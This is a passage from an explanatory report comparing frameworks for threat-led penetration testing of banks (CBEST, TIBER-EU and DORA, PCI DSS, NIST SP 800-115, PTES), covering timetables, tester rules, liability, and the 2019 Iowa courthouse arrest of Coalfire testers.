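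In a July letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), wrote that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in different forms of cyber testing, including stress tests of the whole financial system. He expected these to give more weight to attacks that disrupt several firms at once or spread through shared suppliers. A CBEST test of one bank can reveal that a supplier's account is dangerous, but not what would happen if an attacker used the same supplier to get into ten banks at once.

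## TIBER-EU and DORA (2018 onwards): from a voluntary framework to EU law

CBEST covers one country's financial system, but many European banks operate in several countries. If each national authority designed its own threat-led test, one bank could face several sets of rules for attacks on the same live systems. The Dutch central bank had started its scheme, TIBER-NL (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming), in 2016. The European Central Bank (ECB) wanted authorities across the EU to share one method, so it published the voluntary *TIBER-EU Framework* in May 2018. A country that adopted it could add national details and its own label, such as TIBER-DE in Germany.

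The EU made such tests compulsory for important financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in December 2022. Articles 26 and 27 contain the main duties. Lawmakers left the details to a second, more technical law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), and required its drafters to follow TIBER-EU.

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. Its drafters had modelled it on TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework, and on 11 February the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area) updated TIBER-EU to match the law (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). The Commission formally adopted the delegated regulation two days later, and it came into force on 8 July.

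### Which text is binding

Only DORA and the delegated regulation are legally binding. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, describes the two laws as the "what" of a test and TIBER-EU as the "how". (SSM is the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the euro area's bank supervision system.) If the texts differ, the laws take precedence.

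TIBER-EU and DORA differ on which functions a test must cover. A checklist at the end of the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) puts all of a firm's critical or important functions in scope. These are functions whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. DORA requires a test to cover only "several or all" of them, according to the copy of Article 26 in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). A bank that leaves one function out for a good reason can still comply with the law.

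A firm that completes a test under TIBER-EU should also satisfy DORA, provided its authority ordered the test and the firm meets any formal requirements the authority sets. If a large bank has volunteered for a TIBER test since DORA began to apply, the ECB will not count it as the compulsory one or take it into account when scheduling that test.

### Who must test, and how often

Article 2 of the delegated regulation sets thresholds for each type of firm.

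| Type of firm | Firms that must test unless the authority exempts them |
|---|---|
| Banks | Global and other systemically important institutions, and parts of them |
| Payment institutions | More than €150 billion of payments in each of the past two calendar years |
| Electronic money institutions | The same, or more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding |
| Central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds | All |
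| Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers | All |
| Electronic trading venues | The largest national market share in a class of securities or derivatives, or more than 5% of the EU market, in each of the past two calendar years |
| Insurers and reinsurers | Premiums above €1.5 billion and reserves for claims above €10 billion, with an added asset threshold for life insurers; at least one figure must also pass a much higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums |

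An authority can depart from the thresholds by exempting a listed firm whose importance and technology risks do not justify a test, or by adding a firm that isn't listed. The drafters mention crypto-asset companies as a type that may become important enough to add. Article 26 excludes microenterprises and certain other small firms.

Firms on the final list must test at least every three years, although the authority can ask them to test more or less often. TIBER-EU already treated a three-year interval as normal because of the resources and costs involved.

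### The timetable

The authority starts the test by notifying the firm. It assigns a test manager and at least one deputy, who follow the test through every phase and check that it complies with the rules. The firm remains responsible for running the test and for any damage.

| Step | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial information, including a project plan and code name | Firm | 3 months from notification |
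| Scope specification | Firm | 6 months from notification |
| Threat intelligence report | Intelligence provider | None in law; TIBER-EU suggests 4 to 6 weeks |
| Red team test plan | Testers | None in law; TIBER-EU suggests 2 to 3 weeks |
| Active attack | Testers | At least 12 weeks |
| Red team report | Testers | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
| Blue team report | Defenders | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
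| Replay and purple teaming | Testers and defenders | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Summary report and remediation plan | Firm | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both team reports are complete |
| Attestation | Authority | None in law |

A firm that takes all the time allowed for preparation and closure, and the shortest time TIBER-EU estimates for the rest, needs 26 + 4 + 2 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 62 weeks, plus the time its authority takes to read the reports. At that pace, a firm notified on 8 July 2025, the day the regulation came into force, would submit its remediation plan in mid-September 2026. Some firms may have worked faster, but the first complete tests under the regulation are probably very recent.

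### Preparation

Suppose the payroll bank in the CBEST example is a systemically important bank in the euro area. Within three months of the notification, it names a control team lead and sends the authority a project plan. Once the authority approves both, the lead sets up the control team, which should be small and senior, like CBEST's control group.

Within six months, the bank submits its scope specification, which its board has to approve. The specification lists every critical or important function the bank has identified. For each function it includes in the test, such as salary payments, the bank explains why, names the systems that support the function and the outside companies that run those systems, and proposes flags for the testers to capture. The bank also has to explain why it leaves out any function, such as securities trading.

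Under CBEST the regulator identifies the service to test, but here the bank makes the first selection. The authority sees the full list of functions the bank has classified as critical or important and can withhold approval, so it is harder for the bank to hide a weak function by leaving it out of the test. The list would not reveal a function that the bank had failed to classify as critical or important. For large banks with many functions, the ECB suggests testing a maximum of about ten.

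The control team also assesses the risks of attacking live systems, including the effects on other firms and financial stability. If the authority considers the safeguards inadequate, the team must review them. The bank must hire its testers and intelligence provider before the testing phase begins, and it cannot hire a provider that the authority judges does not meet the legal requirements.

### Threat intelligence and the attack plan

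The intelligence provider researches the bank and its likely attackers, as under CBEST. It can start from a report on threats to the country's financial sector, if the authority supplies one. It then proposes several scenarios that together must target every function in scope.

The control team lead selects at least three scenarios after considering advice from the threat intelligence provider, the testers and the test manager. At least one must include an attack on confidentiality, one on integrity and one on availability. Under these rules, the payroll bank could not test only for changed account numbers, which is what it did under CBEST.

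TIBER-EU allows one of the selected scenarios, called scenario-X, to be "non-threat-led", meaning that it does not have to imitate a known attacker. The payroll bank could use it to try a technique that researchers have demonstrated but no criminal has yet used against a bank. CBEST can leave out such a technique because it focuses on probable attacks. Scenario-X is optional, so a bank can still limit the whole test to threats that have already been observed.

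After the authority approves the intelligence report, the testers write their plan. It contains the expected attack routes, the permitted and forbidden techniques, the ethical limits on tricking staff, any help the testers may need, and a schedule for getting into the systems, through them and out again. Both the control team and the authority must approve the plan and any later changes.

### Twelve weeks of attack

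The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, and longer if the size or complexity of the test calls for it. CBEST requires only a proportionate length. The drafters based the 12-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, so that testers would have time to complete every stage. The 12 weeks cover all scenarios together, so testers who run three one after another would average four weeks on each, though they can also run them at the same time.

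The testers report to the control team and test manager at least once a week. All the parties, including the intelligence provider, must agree on when the attack ends. If the testers find a critical vulnerability, the ECB allows the control team to begin repairs during the test, in close consultation with the test manager and with as little effect on the test as possible.

Like CBEST, the regulation allows leg-ups when the testers have no reasonable alternative, including when they run out of time. Most leg-ups come from the approved plan, each with a deadline. The control team and test manager can agree to others during the attack. TIBER-EU advises against handing the testers a flag or switching off security controls for them. In the payroll example, the control team could provide an account that reaches the gateway, but should not turn off the alert that the account triggers.

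### Suspension, and what happens when secrecy fails

The control team lead may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances that risk damage to data or assets, or disruption to critical functions, at the firm, its suppliers, its counterparts or in the financial sector. Under the ECB guide, the control team orders a pause "in agreement with" the test manager, but the regulation gives the power to the lead alone. The regulation takes precedence, so a lead who sees the payroll gateway failing at midnight can presumably stop the attack before reaching the test manager.

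Detection does not necessarily end the test. If the bank's security staff notice the attack, they may still think it is real. The control team then has to contain their response, as in CBEST, and propose a way to continue in secret, which the test manager must approve. With that approval, the control team can tell a particular defender about the test and ask them to keep it secret.

If there is no other way to continue, the control team can ask the authority to approve a limited purple-team exercise. Purple teaming is joint work by the testers and defenders, and the regulation's preamble describes three forms of it for this situation:

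- In "catch and release", the defenders detect the testers and then let them resume the attack.
- In "war gaming", the participants work through a more complex scenario, which can also test strategic decisions.
- In a "collaborative proof of concept", both teams check together whether a particular defence works.

This saves some of the value of an expensive test, but defenders who know about the attack cannot show whether they would have noticed it unprompted. The time spent on the exercise still counts towards the 12 weeks. If the secret came out at the end of week three and the authority approved, the remaining nine weeks could in principle be run openly, and the test would still meet the legal minimum.

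If someone tells the defenders about a test, the consequences can be more serious than if they detect it. The ECB warns large banks that if the defenders know about the test and could undermine it, the test manager may escalate the matter or decide that the conditions for an attestation have not been met. The authority will have to judge whether the defenders worked out that they were being tested or were told.

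### Reports, replay and purple teaming

When the attack ends, the control team lead tells the blue team that it was a test. The testers then have four weeks to write their report, which covers which flags they captured or missed, which routes worked or failed, any leg-ups, and the causes of each successful attack.

The defenders write their own report. For each step the testers describe, they list what they detected and the matching log entries. They also analyse the causes and comment on the testers' findings. In the payroll bank example, the report would include the alert that someone dismissed as routine maintenance and the time it arrived. In CBEST, the testers assess the defenders' response after interviewing them. Under TIBER-EU, the authority gets both sides' accounts of the attack and can check where they disagree.

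The two teams replay the attack step by step, then do a purple-team exercise, which is compulsory even if the test stayed secret. The exercise covers weaknesses found in the test and, where relevant, questions the testers had no time to explore. The payroll bank's teams could repeat the last stage with another supplier's account and see whether the staff dismiss that alert too. The exercise can be a tabletop discussion or run on live systems.

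These deadlines are hard to meet together. Both teams are meant to have both reports before the replay, but the blue team report, the replay and the purple-team exercise are all due by the end of week ten. A blue team that submits its report at the deadline leaves no time for the two exercises, so in practice it needs to have most of the report ready a week or two early.

The authority checks that both reports are complete. The firm then has eight weeks to submit a summary report and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan has to describe the weakness and its root cause, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion date, who is responsible, and the risks of not making the repair. The regulation does not set a deadline for the repairs or require a retest like the one in PCI DSS. Supervisors have to follow up on the plan, and the firm's next compulsory test may be three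 years away.

### Attestation

At the end, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the firm performed the test according to the requirements (Article 26(7), reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*). The attestation does not certify that the firm's defences held, so the payroll bank could receive one even if it lost control of every file on its gateway.

The attestation includes the dates, the functions in scope, any of those functions that went untested, the length of the attack in days, whether the firm used internal testers, and the documents the authority examined. It need not include leg-ups or the number of days the testers spent working openly with the defenders. The summary report must include both, but someone who reads only the attestation could mistake a test that lost its secrecy in week three for a fully covert one.

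The list of what the attestation must contain also has a drafting error. The attestation has to state whether the firm used "Article 5(3), second subparagraph", but Article 5 has only two paragraphs. The reference is probably to the exception for underqualified providers, which is now in Article 7, because TIBER-EU's version of the list includes whether the providers met the required standards.

A test manager can also refuse to recognise a test. Possible reasons, according to the ECB, include providers who do not fulfil their role, foul play by anyone involved, and gross negligence that compromises the test. The manager should warn the control team early enough to correct the problem, if possible. A firm whose test loses recognition may still finish it for its own benefit, but the ECB can require a large bank to repeat it.

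### Who may attack the bank

DORA requires testers to be "of the highest suitability and reputability" (Advisera, *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*). They must be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. The delegated regulation also sets a minimum level of experience.

| Requirement | Intelligence provider | External testers |
|---|---|---|
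| References from earlier work | 3 | 5 |
| Manager's experience | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other staff | At least one person with 2 years | At least two people with 2 years each |
| The team's combined earlier assignments | 3 | 5 |

Both teams need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. One company can supply both, but it has to keep them separate. The regulation does not require a specific examination like those CREST runs for CBEST, so a bank has to judge for itself whether a certificate meets recognised market standards.

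The regulation also forbids certain acts, whereas the NIST SP 800-115 template leaves such restrictions to the parties. Testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation, change data in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupt a critical function, attack systems outside the scope or disclose the results without permission. The ECB recommends that contracts also ban blackmail, threats and bribery. These are obvious choices for a real criminal, so even a threat-led test does not cover everything a real attacker might do.

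After the attack, the testers clean up much as PTES requires. They also have to plan for the bank's backups, because restoring one made during the test could bring their malware back, even a year later.

### Limits on internal testers

The largest banks must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees. The authority must first check that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest, as ISO Docs' *Article 27, Requirements For Testers For The Carrying Out Of TLPT* sets out. Even then, the intelligence provider must be external.

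An internal testing team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. Firms that use internal testers must use an external team for every third test, so a firm tested every three years could go nine years between external tests.

TIBER-EU is stricter than the law and allows internal testers only in exceptional circumstances. The ECB points out that internal testers know what the firm's defences can detect, which few outsiders would know. They may also be so used to the firm's systems that they overlook something an outsider would question. The ECB recommends adding at least an experienced external manager to the team.

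### Shared suppliers and joint tests

DORA allows financial firms that share a technology provider to test it together in a "pooled" test, to cover attacks that reach many firms through one supplier. At least one scenario must include the provider's systems that support the firms' critical functions. A "joint" test is for firms in the same group that share systems, or firms that use the same provider within a group.

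In either kind of test, one firm leads and one authority coordinates, but each firm's control team still assesses its own risks. Suppose ten banks use the supplier of the payroll gateway. A pooled test could show whether one engineer's stolen account would open all ten gateways, and whether any bank would warn the others. But ten control teams, the supplier and perhaps several authorities would all have to keep the test secret. The ECB recommends limiting the number of parties for this reason.

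Pooled tests may be rare among large banks. The ECB will consider one only in exceptional cases, if a bank proposes it and the supplier is willing. A supplier with hundreds of other customers has reason to refuse an attack on live systems they share. Joint tests are easier to arrange, and under the delegated regulation they are preferable to individual tests if they would save resources without making the test less sound.

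### One test for several authorities

Suppose the payroll bank also has branches in four other EU countries. Its own authority normally leads the test and identifies which other authorities to involve, based on where the bank runs its critical functions. Those authorities have 20 working days to choose whether to observe or assign their own test manager. Observers receive the scope specification, summary report, remediation plan and attestation. The lead authority can limit how many authorities take part, since approvals could take up much of the time in a test with five test managers.

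The attestation lets authorities recognise a test that they did not run, so the bank undergoes one test instead of five. But the attestation only confirms that the test followed the rules. An authority that wants to know whether the payroll service in its own country is safe has to read the summary report and check that the test covered the systems used there.

### What changed between 2018 and 2025

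In TIBER-EU, the small group that knows about the test, called the White Team in the ECB's older *TIBER-EU White Team Guidance*, is now called the Control Team. Other changes affect the test itself. The 2018 framework accepted only external testers, but the new one also allows internal teams because DORA does. Purple teaming was optional in 2018 and is now compulsory. The framework also includes the regulation's deadlines and minimum contents for each document, which makes tests in different countries easier to compare.

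The supervisor's role varies more, because TIBER-EU lets each authority decide whether a firm's supervisors take part in the test. The framework describes a test as a learning experience and a "snapshot". Both the framework and the regulation strongly encourage authorities to keep test managers out of the firm's supervision during the test. The ECB also wants a test to serve as "an effective supervisory tool". The team that supervises a large bank is consulted on the scope and later assesses the results and the remediation plan, so the bank has the same reason to hide its weaknesses as under CBEST.

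### Cost and the shortage of testers

Firms usually object that compulsory tests are expensive and that too few testers are qualified to run them. The authorities partly accept the first objection. The ECB gives cost as a reason for the three-year interval, and the European Commission restricts the duty to firms important enough to justify it. Joint tests and mutual recognition should save money for groups that work across borders. But a smaller firm just above a threshold still has to pay for two specialist teams, at least 12 weeks of attack and more than a year of its own managers' time.

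To address the shortage, the Commission allows firms, in exceptional circumstances, to hire providers who do not meet all the rules on references, experience and insurance. The firm must reduce the added risk and record how it did so, and the authority can block the contract. DORA's own requirements still apply.

The total number of testers may not be the main difficulty. If one team needs two weeks to plan, 12 to attack and four to write its report, it could complete eight tests in three years. Testing 100 firms in that time would take at least 13 teams working without a break, which seems achievable for a market the size of the EU. This rough estimate leaves out holidays, the replay and purple-team exercises, and longer attacks on complex firms, all of which raise the number of teams needed.

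The shortage is more likely to matter when authorities notify many firms at once, or when a test needs people who speak a particular language and have no conflict of interest with the bank or its suppliers. Authorities can ease the first problem by spreading the notifications over the three years. The exception for underqualified providers helps with the second, but it lets less experienced people attack live production systems, which is the risk the experience rules are meant to reduce.

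## One bank tested under all five: rules of engagement and reports compared

The payroll bank has so far been either a UK bank or a euro-area one. Suppose it is now a group with a bank in each. Both banks send salaries and other transfers through one payment service, which runs on a cloud supplier's shared systems. Customers can also pay loan instalments by card, and the card system runs on the same cloud behind its own firewall.

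The UK regulators can request a CBEST test of the UK bank, and an EU authority can order a threat-led test of its euro-area subsidiary. The group's acquirer expects regular tests of the card system. NIST SP 800-115 and PTES apply only if the group writes them into its contract with the testers.

| | NIST SP 800-115 | PTES | PCI DSS | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a test happens | The bank | The bank | Card brands and acquirer, by contract | UK regulator | EU or national authority |
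| Force | Voluntary outside US federal agencies | None unless in the contract | Contractual | Supervisory request | EU law |
| Scope unit | Listed systems and networks | Agreed targets, tied to a business goal | Cardholder data environment and critical systems | Important business services | Critical or important functions |
| Who knows | The bank chooses | The bank chooses, but someone there must know the dates | The bank chooses | Control group, regulator and providers | Control team, authority and providers |
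| Tester qualifications | Vetted, skilled and experienced | None set | Qualified and independent | Accredited firms with CREST-certified staff | Set references and years of experience |
| Live systems | Live or a copy | Usually live; overload tests on a copy | Not fixed in Requirement 11.4 | Live, unless law or ethics prevents it | Live |
| Minimum effort | None | None in days | Nine elements of method, no minimum days | In proportion to the scope | 12 weeks of active attack |
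| Frequency | Set by the bank's policy | None | 12 months, and after significant change | Set by the regulator | Normally three years |
| Report readers | Security chiefs, managers and system owners | Executives and technical staff | The bank and its assessor | Board, technical leaders and regulator | Both teams, control team and authority |
| Follow-up | Repair plan; retest optional | Retest if the contract includes one | Repair and retest | Remediation plan that supervisors track | Remediation plan that supervisors track |

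The unit of scope largely determines where a tester starts. Under an SP 800-115 plan, she starts by scanning a list of internet addresses. Under PTES, she starts from what would hurt the bank most. PTES gives the example of a card-industry test in which reaching the card numbers is the secondary goal. The primary goal is to connect the breach to whatever the company's business depends on, which here is probably the payment service. Under PCI DSS, she starts with the card system and may never touch a salary payment. Under CBEST or TIBER-EU, the testers might begin by emailing one of the supplier's engineers, because the intelligence report describes a gang that works that way.

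Who decides on the test matters most when the timing is bad, such as when the group is about to move its payment service to new servers. NIST SP 800-115 allows a planned upgrade as a reason to wait, so the group can run a voluntary test after the move. If the move significantly changes the card system, PCI DSS requires a new test afterwards. Under CBEST and DORA, the group can ask for a different date but cannot set one.

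The minimum effort affects the price. At the $1,500 daily rate from the earlier PTES example, one tester costs $7,500 for a five-day test and $90,000 for 12 weeks of attacks. A threat-led test also needs several testers and a separate intelligence team.

### The tester reaches a supplier's system

Suppose the tester breaks into the payment service and finds a link to a console that the supplier's engineers use to manage many customers' systems. The console is not on her list of targets.

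Under SP 800-115, she needs permission to depart from the plan, normally in writing and from the person who signed it. But a bank executive cannot authorise an attack on the supplier's console. SP 800-115 says that the owner of a third-party network must usually consent in writing, and it treats systems shared by several organisations similarly. PTES also requires the supplier's own permission. It says the testers should already have a security contact at the supplier for flaws that could affect other customers, so she can call that person.

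PCI DSS gives the bank some leverage over the supplier, which must either support its customers' external tests or show them evidence of its own tests. That duty covers the infrastructure the bank uses, so it probably doesn't include a right to attack a console that controls other companies' systems.

CBEST deals with most of this earlier. The project cannot move past procurement until the bank confirms to the regulator that it has suitable contracts with its intelligence and testing firms. The Bank of England also makes the testing firm responsible for having permission to attack the systems in scope, so that the firm does not break the Computer Misuse Act. If the supplier has a representative in the control group, the testers can get an answer quickly. The EU rules forbid attacking systems outside the scope and require both the control team and the authority to approve any change to the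 test plan.

In each case, she should stop at the console's login page. The documents help much less if she doesn't realise the console belongs to someone else, because they mostly deal with ownership before the attack starts.

### The test causes an outage

Suppose one of the tester's exploits freezes the bank's payment service the night before thousands of salaries are due. SP 800-115 recommends that she stop until the bank has dealt with the incident and approved a restart. CBEST's control group can order a halt at any time, and under the EU rules the control team lead can suspend the test. Requirement 11.4 of PCI DSS has no clause on outages, so the bank and testers have to cover them in their rules of engagement.

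The documents differ most on who pays for damage. In NIST SP 800-115, Scarfone and colleagues want outside testers to assume some of the risk, because they may be responsible for damage to the client. Under PTES, the client signs a document that frees the tester from liability for crashes. A contract that cites both without stating which takes precedence therefore gives opposite answers about who covers the cost of the late salaries.

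The supervisory frameworks don't fully settle who pays when a test causes damage either. CBEST contracts must include clauses on disruption and how to escalate problems, but the guide does not divide the cost between the parties. The EU rules leave the bank responsible for damage and require the testers to have insurance against misconduct and negligence. If a careful tester crashes a fragile server, the bank may have to bear the loss.

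The group should also agree on a numerical threshold for stopping the test, since words such as "disruption" are hard to apply at night. For example, the testers could stop whenever the service goes five minutes without completing a payment.

### The tester finds a real intruder

The tester finds a hidden program on the payment server, and nobody on her team installed it. SP 800-115 has the clearest instructions, which are to report it immediately and leave the affected systems alone while the bank responds. PTES requires her to hand over her own logs but leaves the response to the bank.

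CBEST requires the intelligence provider to tell the control group at once about an imminent threat. The guide has no equivalent instruction for testers who find a real intruder during their simulated attack, although the control group must report significant concerns to the regulator. Under the EU rules, the danger to data or critical functions would probably justify suspending the test. Requirement 11.4 of PCI DSS does not cover this situation.

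A covert test makes it harder to respond to a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues point out that covert testers can use an independent internet connection so that security staff cannot trace their activity back to the test. The bank's staff then cannot distinguish the testers' activity from the intruder's. The control group can compare the activity with the testers' logs, but it may have to tell the responders about the test so that they don't spend hours investigating it. Under CBEST, adding anyone to the control group requires the regulator's approval, and the guide states no exception for emergencies. The bank should agree on an exception with the regulator before the test begins.

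### The defenders notice on the second day

If the bank detects the tester during a PCI DSS test, little changes. The guidance recommends that the bank configure its defences not to block her, so she notes the alert and carries on.

PTES allows defenders to block a tester's traffic in a black-box test that also measures the security team, but blocking may not make sense when she is testing many systems in cooperation with that team. Either way, she should record when the defenders noticed her and how intensive her scan was at the time. SP 800-115 leaves the response after detection to the test plan, which should at least prevent the bank from reporting the test to outside bodies as a breach.

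Under CBEST, an analyst who spots a strange login has produced a useful result. But if the analyst works out that the login is part of a test, the control group must tell the regulator immediately. The Bank of England does not specify how the test should then continue.

Under the EU rules, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret, with a limited purple-team exercise as the last resort. The attack must last at least 84 days, and 82 remain at the end of the second day, so both sides have good reason to save the covert test.

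### When the signatory's authority is in dispute

In the tests described so far, everyone has agreed on who owns the systems. In Iowa in 2019, however, a sheriff had two testers arrested despite their signed authorisation, because he thought the signatories had no right to give it.

The state's court administration had hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. At first the state said it had only wanted tests of electronic access to court records, but the Associated Press (2019) reported that the $75,000 contract included a physical penetration test. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reported that the testers were allowed to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas. They were not allowed to force doors open or try to subvert alarms.

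Much of the detail comes from the testers' side of a later lawsuit. According to *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), the rules of engagement permitted lockpicking and listed the Dallas County Courthouse as a target. The court administration did not want local police to know in advance. Its staff signed a letter for the testers to show anyone who stopped them.

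Shortly after midnight on 11 September, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off the courthouse alarm and waited for the police. They showed the letter, and a sergeant phoned one of its signers, who confirmed that it covered the test. At 12:54 a deputy told the two men they could leave. Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later and told them the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts. Deputies arrested them at 1:04.

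KrebsOnSecurity quotes a more complicated account from Ars Technica, in which one contact listed on the letter did not answer and another doubted the men had permission for physical break-ins. The sheriff also believed the men had broken the contract by using a tool on the door and trying to turn off the alarm. Coalfire denied that the men had tried to turn it off.

The testers spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of third-degree burglary and possessing burglary tools, and a court raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them on 30 January 2020.

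The contract was unclear about more than the building. An official summary of a state senate hearing, the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), records three disagreements:

- Court officials said that tests outside the hours of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed their approval and that they knew of no request for one. The testers' filing states that the rules allowed physical attacks between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m.
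- Officials had expected the testers to use lockpicks only in secure areas that the courts controlled.
- The courthouse also contained county offices, and the sheriff provided its security. Nobody had told the county about the test.

Before an earlier test in 2015, officials had told Coalfire that the courts did not control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire based the new contract on the 2015 documents, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it. The case supports Scarfone and colleagues' recommendation to involve legal advisers in every intrusive test.

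A law firm that the courts hired to investigate also found the contract ambiguous, the Associated Press (2019) reported in October. The firm concluded that the courts seemed to have authority over security in their own parts of a courthouse, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but it could not say whether that authority extended to the rest of the building. The chief justice then banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers, and ordered court staff to involve lawyers and consult local officials. The ban should prevent another arrest, but the courts can no longer test whether a burglar could get in at night.

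The PTES questionnaire for physical tests might have exposed the problem, because it covers whether the building is a shared facility and whether a third party employs the guards. But PTES does not explain whose signature is enough when the answers conflict. After the charges were dropped, Chris Nickerson, who helped found PTES, said the industry had no good standard for checking that the city, the state and the building's owner all agreed.

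In January 2026, Dallas County agreed to pay De Mercurio and Wynn $600,000 to settle their suit for wrongful arrest and defamation, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. The two men wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the settlement confirmed that their work was authorised. But a settlement is not a ruling on who could authorise entry to the building, so that question remains open.

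The banking group could easily make the same mistake. The UK bank's chief security officer might sign for "the group's payment service", although the subsidiary is a separate company and the supplier owns the servers. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his firm would typically accept a chief security officer's instruction to test a list of addresses. After the arrests, he was asking when a lawyer should check such an instruction. The group should get signatures from both banks and the supplier. The testers also need to know who owns the building and who answers its alarm if they will enter an office.

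### One finding in five reports

Suppose the tester finds a payment administrator's password in a script on a drive that most office staff can read. She logs in with it and discovers that she could release a transfer without a second person's approval. The main message of each report might be:

- NIST SP 800-115: Staff stored an administrator's password in a readable script because nobody enforces the password policy. Change the password, remove it from the script and enforce the policy.
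- PTES: Anyone with an ordinary employee's access could send money out of the bank. The report shows the route step by step, along with the defences that worked.
- PCI DSS: The stolen account can, or cannot, affect the security of card data.
- CBEST: A criminal gang could use a staff account to release payments, which would harm customers who depend on their salaries.
- TIBER-EU: The testers captured the payment flag. The defenders' logs contain the login, but nobody investigated it.

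The severity rating could vary just as much. SP 800-115 refers testers to a database of published flaws, which has no entry for a password in this bank's script, so the rating depends on the tester's judgement. Under PTES, the finding contributes to an overall score. PCI DSS uses the bank's own ranking of risks. If the account and the systems it opens could not affect card data, the bank might not have to fix the problem to comply, even though an intruder could steal millions through it. CBEST's implementation guide has no severity scale, but the bank has to explain what each technical finding means for its business. The EU remediation plan must give each repair a priority.

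NIST SP 800-115 tells testers to notify the bank's named contact immediately if they gain administrator rights on a critical system. In an open test, the bank can then change the compromised password the same day. In a covert test, an unexplained change might alert the administrator, so the control team has to weigh the danger of leaving the password in use against the value of keeping the test secret. The ECB allows repairs to critical flaws during a test, in close consultation with the test manager.

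CBEST requires the bank to remove the administrator's name from the regulator's copy, although the name may help the bank's technical staff. PTES requires the testers to mask the password in every version. SP 800-115 suggests separate reports for different readers and relies mainly on encryption and limited access to protect them. Under PCI DSS, the assessor sees the test results, while the acquirer may see only the attestation of compliance. Under TIBER-EU, authorities that only observe the test get the summary report and remediation plan rather than the two teams' full accounts.

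All five call for more than a new password. If the script needs a password to run, someone may paste the new one into it the next day. The bank also has to change how scripts log in and should probably require a second person to approve each transfer.

Of the five, only PCI DSS always requires testers to retest such a repair, provided the finding falls under its rules. Under SP 800-115, a signed statement would be enough, while CBEST and the EU rules rely on supervisors to follow up.

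A PTES contract that includes a retest also sets a deadline for it. If the contract allows 30 days and the bank needs 90 to rebuild its scripts, the retest will come too early or not at all. PTES advises testers to grant a client's request for an extension, as long as the client still pays on the original date.

### Whether one test can satisfy several

One test can satisfy both CBEST and DORA, but only if the authorities agree beforehand. The group has to tell the UK regulators that it wants a cross-jurisdictional test, then contact the EU authority itself. The Bank of England requires the authorities to settle the process, meetings, documents and responsibilities before the kick-off meeting. The test must meet CBEST's minimum criteria, and the EU authority must have ordered it.

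The joint test would have to follow the stricter rule wherever the two frameworks differ:

- The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. CBEST's indicative 14-week testing phase also includes planning, assessments and review, so it would need to be longer.
- The providers have CBEST accreditation and also meet the EU rules on references, experience and insurance.
- The scenarios include attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The parties also consider dishonest employees and attacks through suppliers.
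- The testers deliver a draft report within about two weeks, as CBEST generally expects, although the EU rules allow four.
- The defenders write their own report and take part in the replay and purple-team exercise for the EU. The providers complete CBEST's two capability assessments for the UK.

This is a lot of work, but attacking the same payment service twice would cost more and put it at risk twice. The saving depends partly on timing. If the UK regulators want a test in 2027 and the EU authority schedules its own for 2029, the group may have to run both tests.

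PCI DSS is much harder to include. A red team that reaches the payment service through one stolen password has not tested the whole perimeter of the card system, or every type of software flaw that the standard lists. The tests also need different conditions, since a red team needs the bank's active defences switched on. If a red team tests the card system's firewall thoroughly and records the results, the group might reuse that work as part of its PCI evidence. But it would still need the other PCI tests every year.

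Over three years, the group therefore needs at least three internal and three external tests of the card system, three tests of its segmentation, and one joint threat-led test. If it counts as a service provider, it needs six segmentation tests. It makes sense to run a PCI DSS test and fix the flaws before the threat-led test begins, so that an expensive red team doesn't spend its first weeks finding default passwords.

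SP 800-115 and PTES are easier to combine with the others because they mostly supply working methods. The group could use SP 800-115's rules-of-engagement template and PTES's scoping questionnaire, and follow SP 800-115's logging advice in every test. Some buyers already combine guides. A US government contract template, GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, lists SP 800-115 alongside other NIST guides on subjects such as incident handling and mobile forensics.

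A contract that only lists the five documents would give the testers conflicting instructions, as the outage example shows, so it should also state which one takes precedence. EU law has to come first for the subsidiary's test, and the CBEST criteria for the UK bank's. The card rules govern the card system, and the two voluntary guides fill the remaining gaps. Liability needs its own clause, because the group can't rely on any of the five to settle who pays if an outage holds up salaries for a morning.

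## What the tests find and how far their results can be trusted

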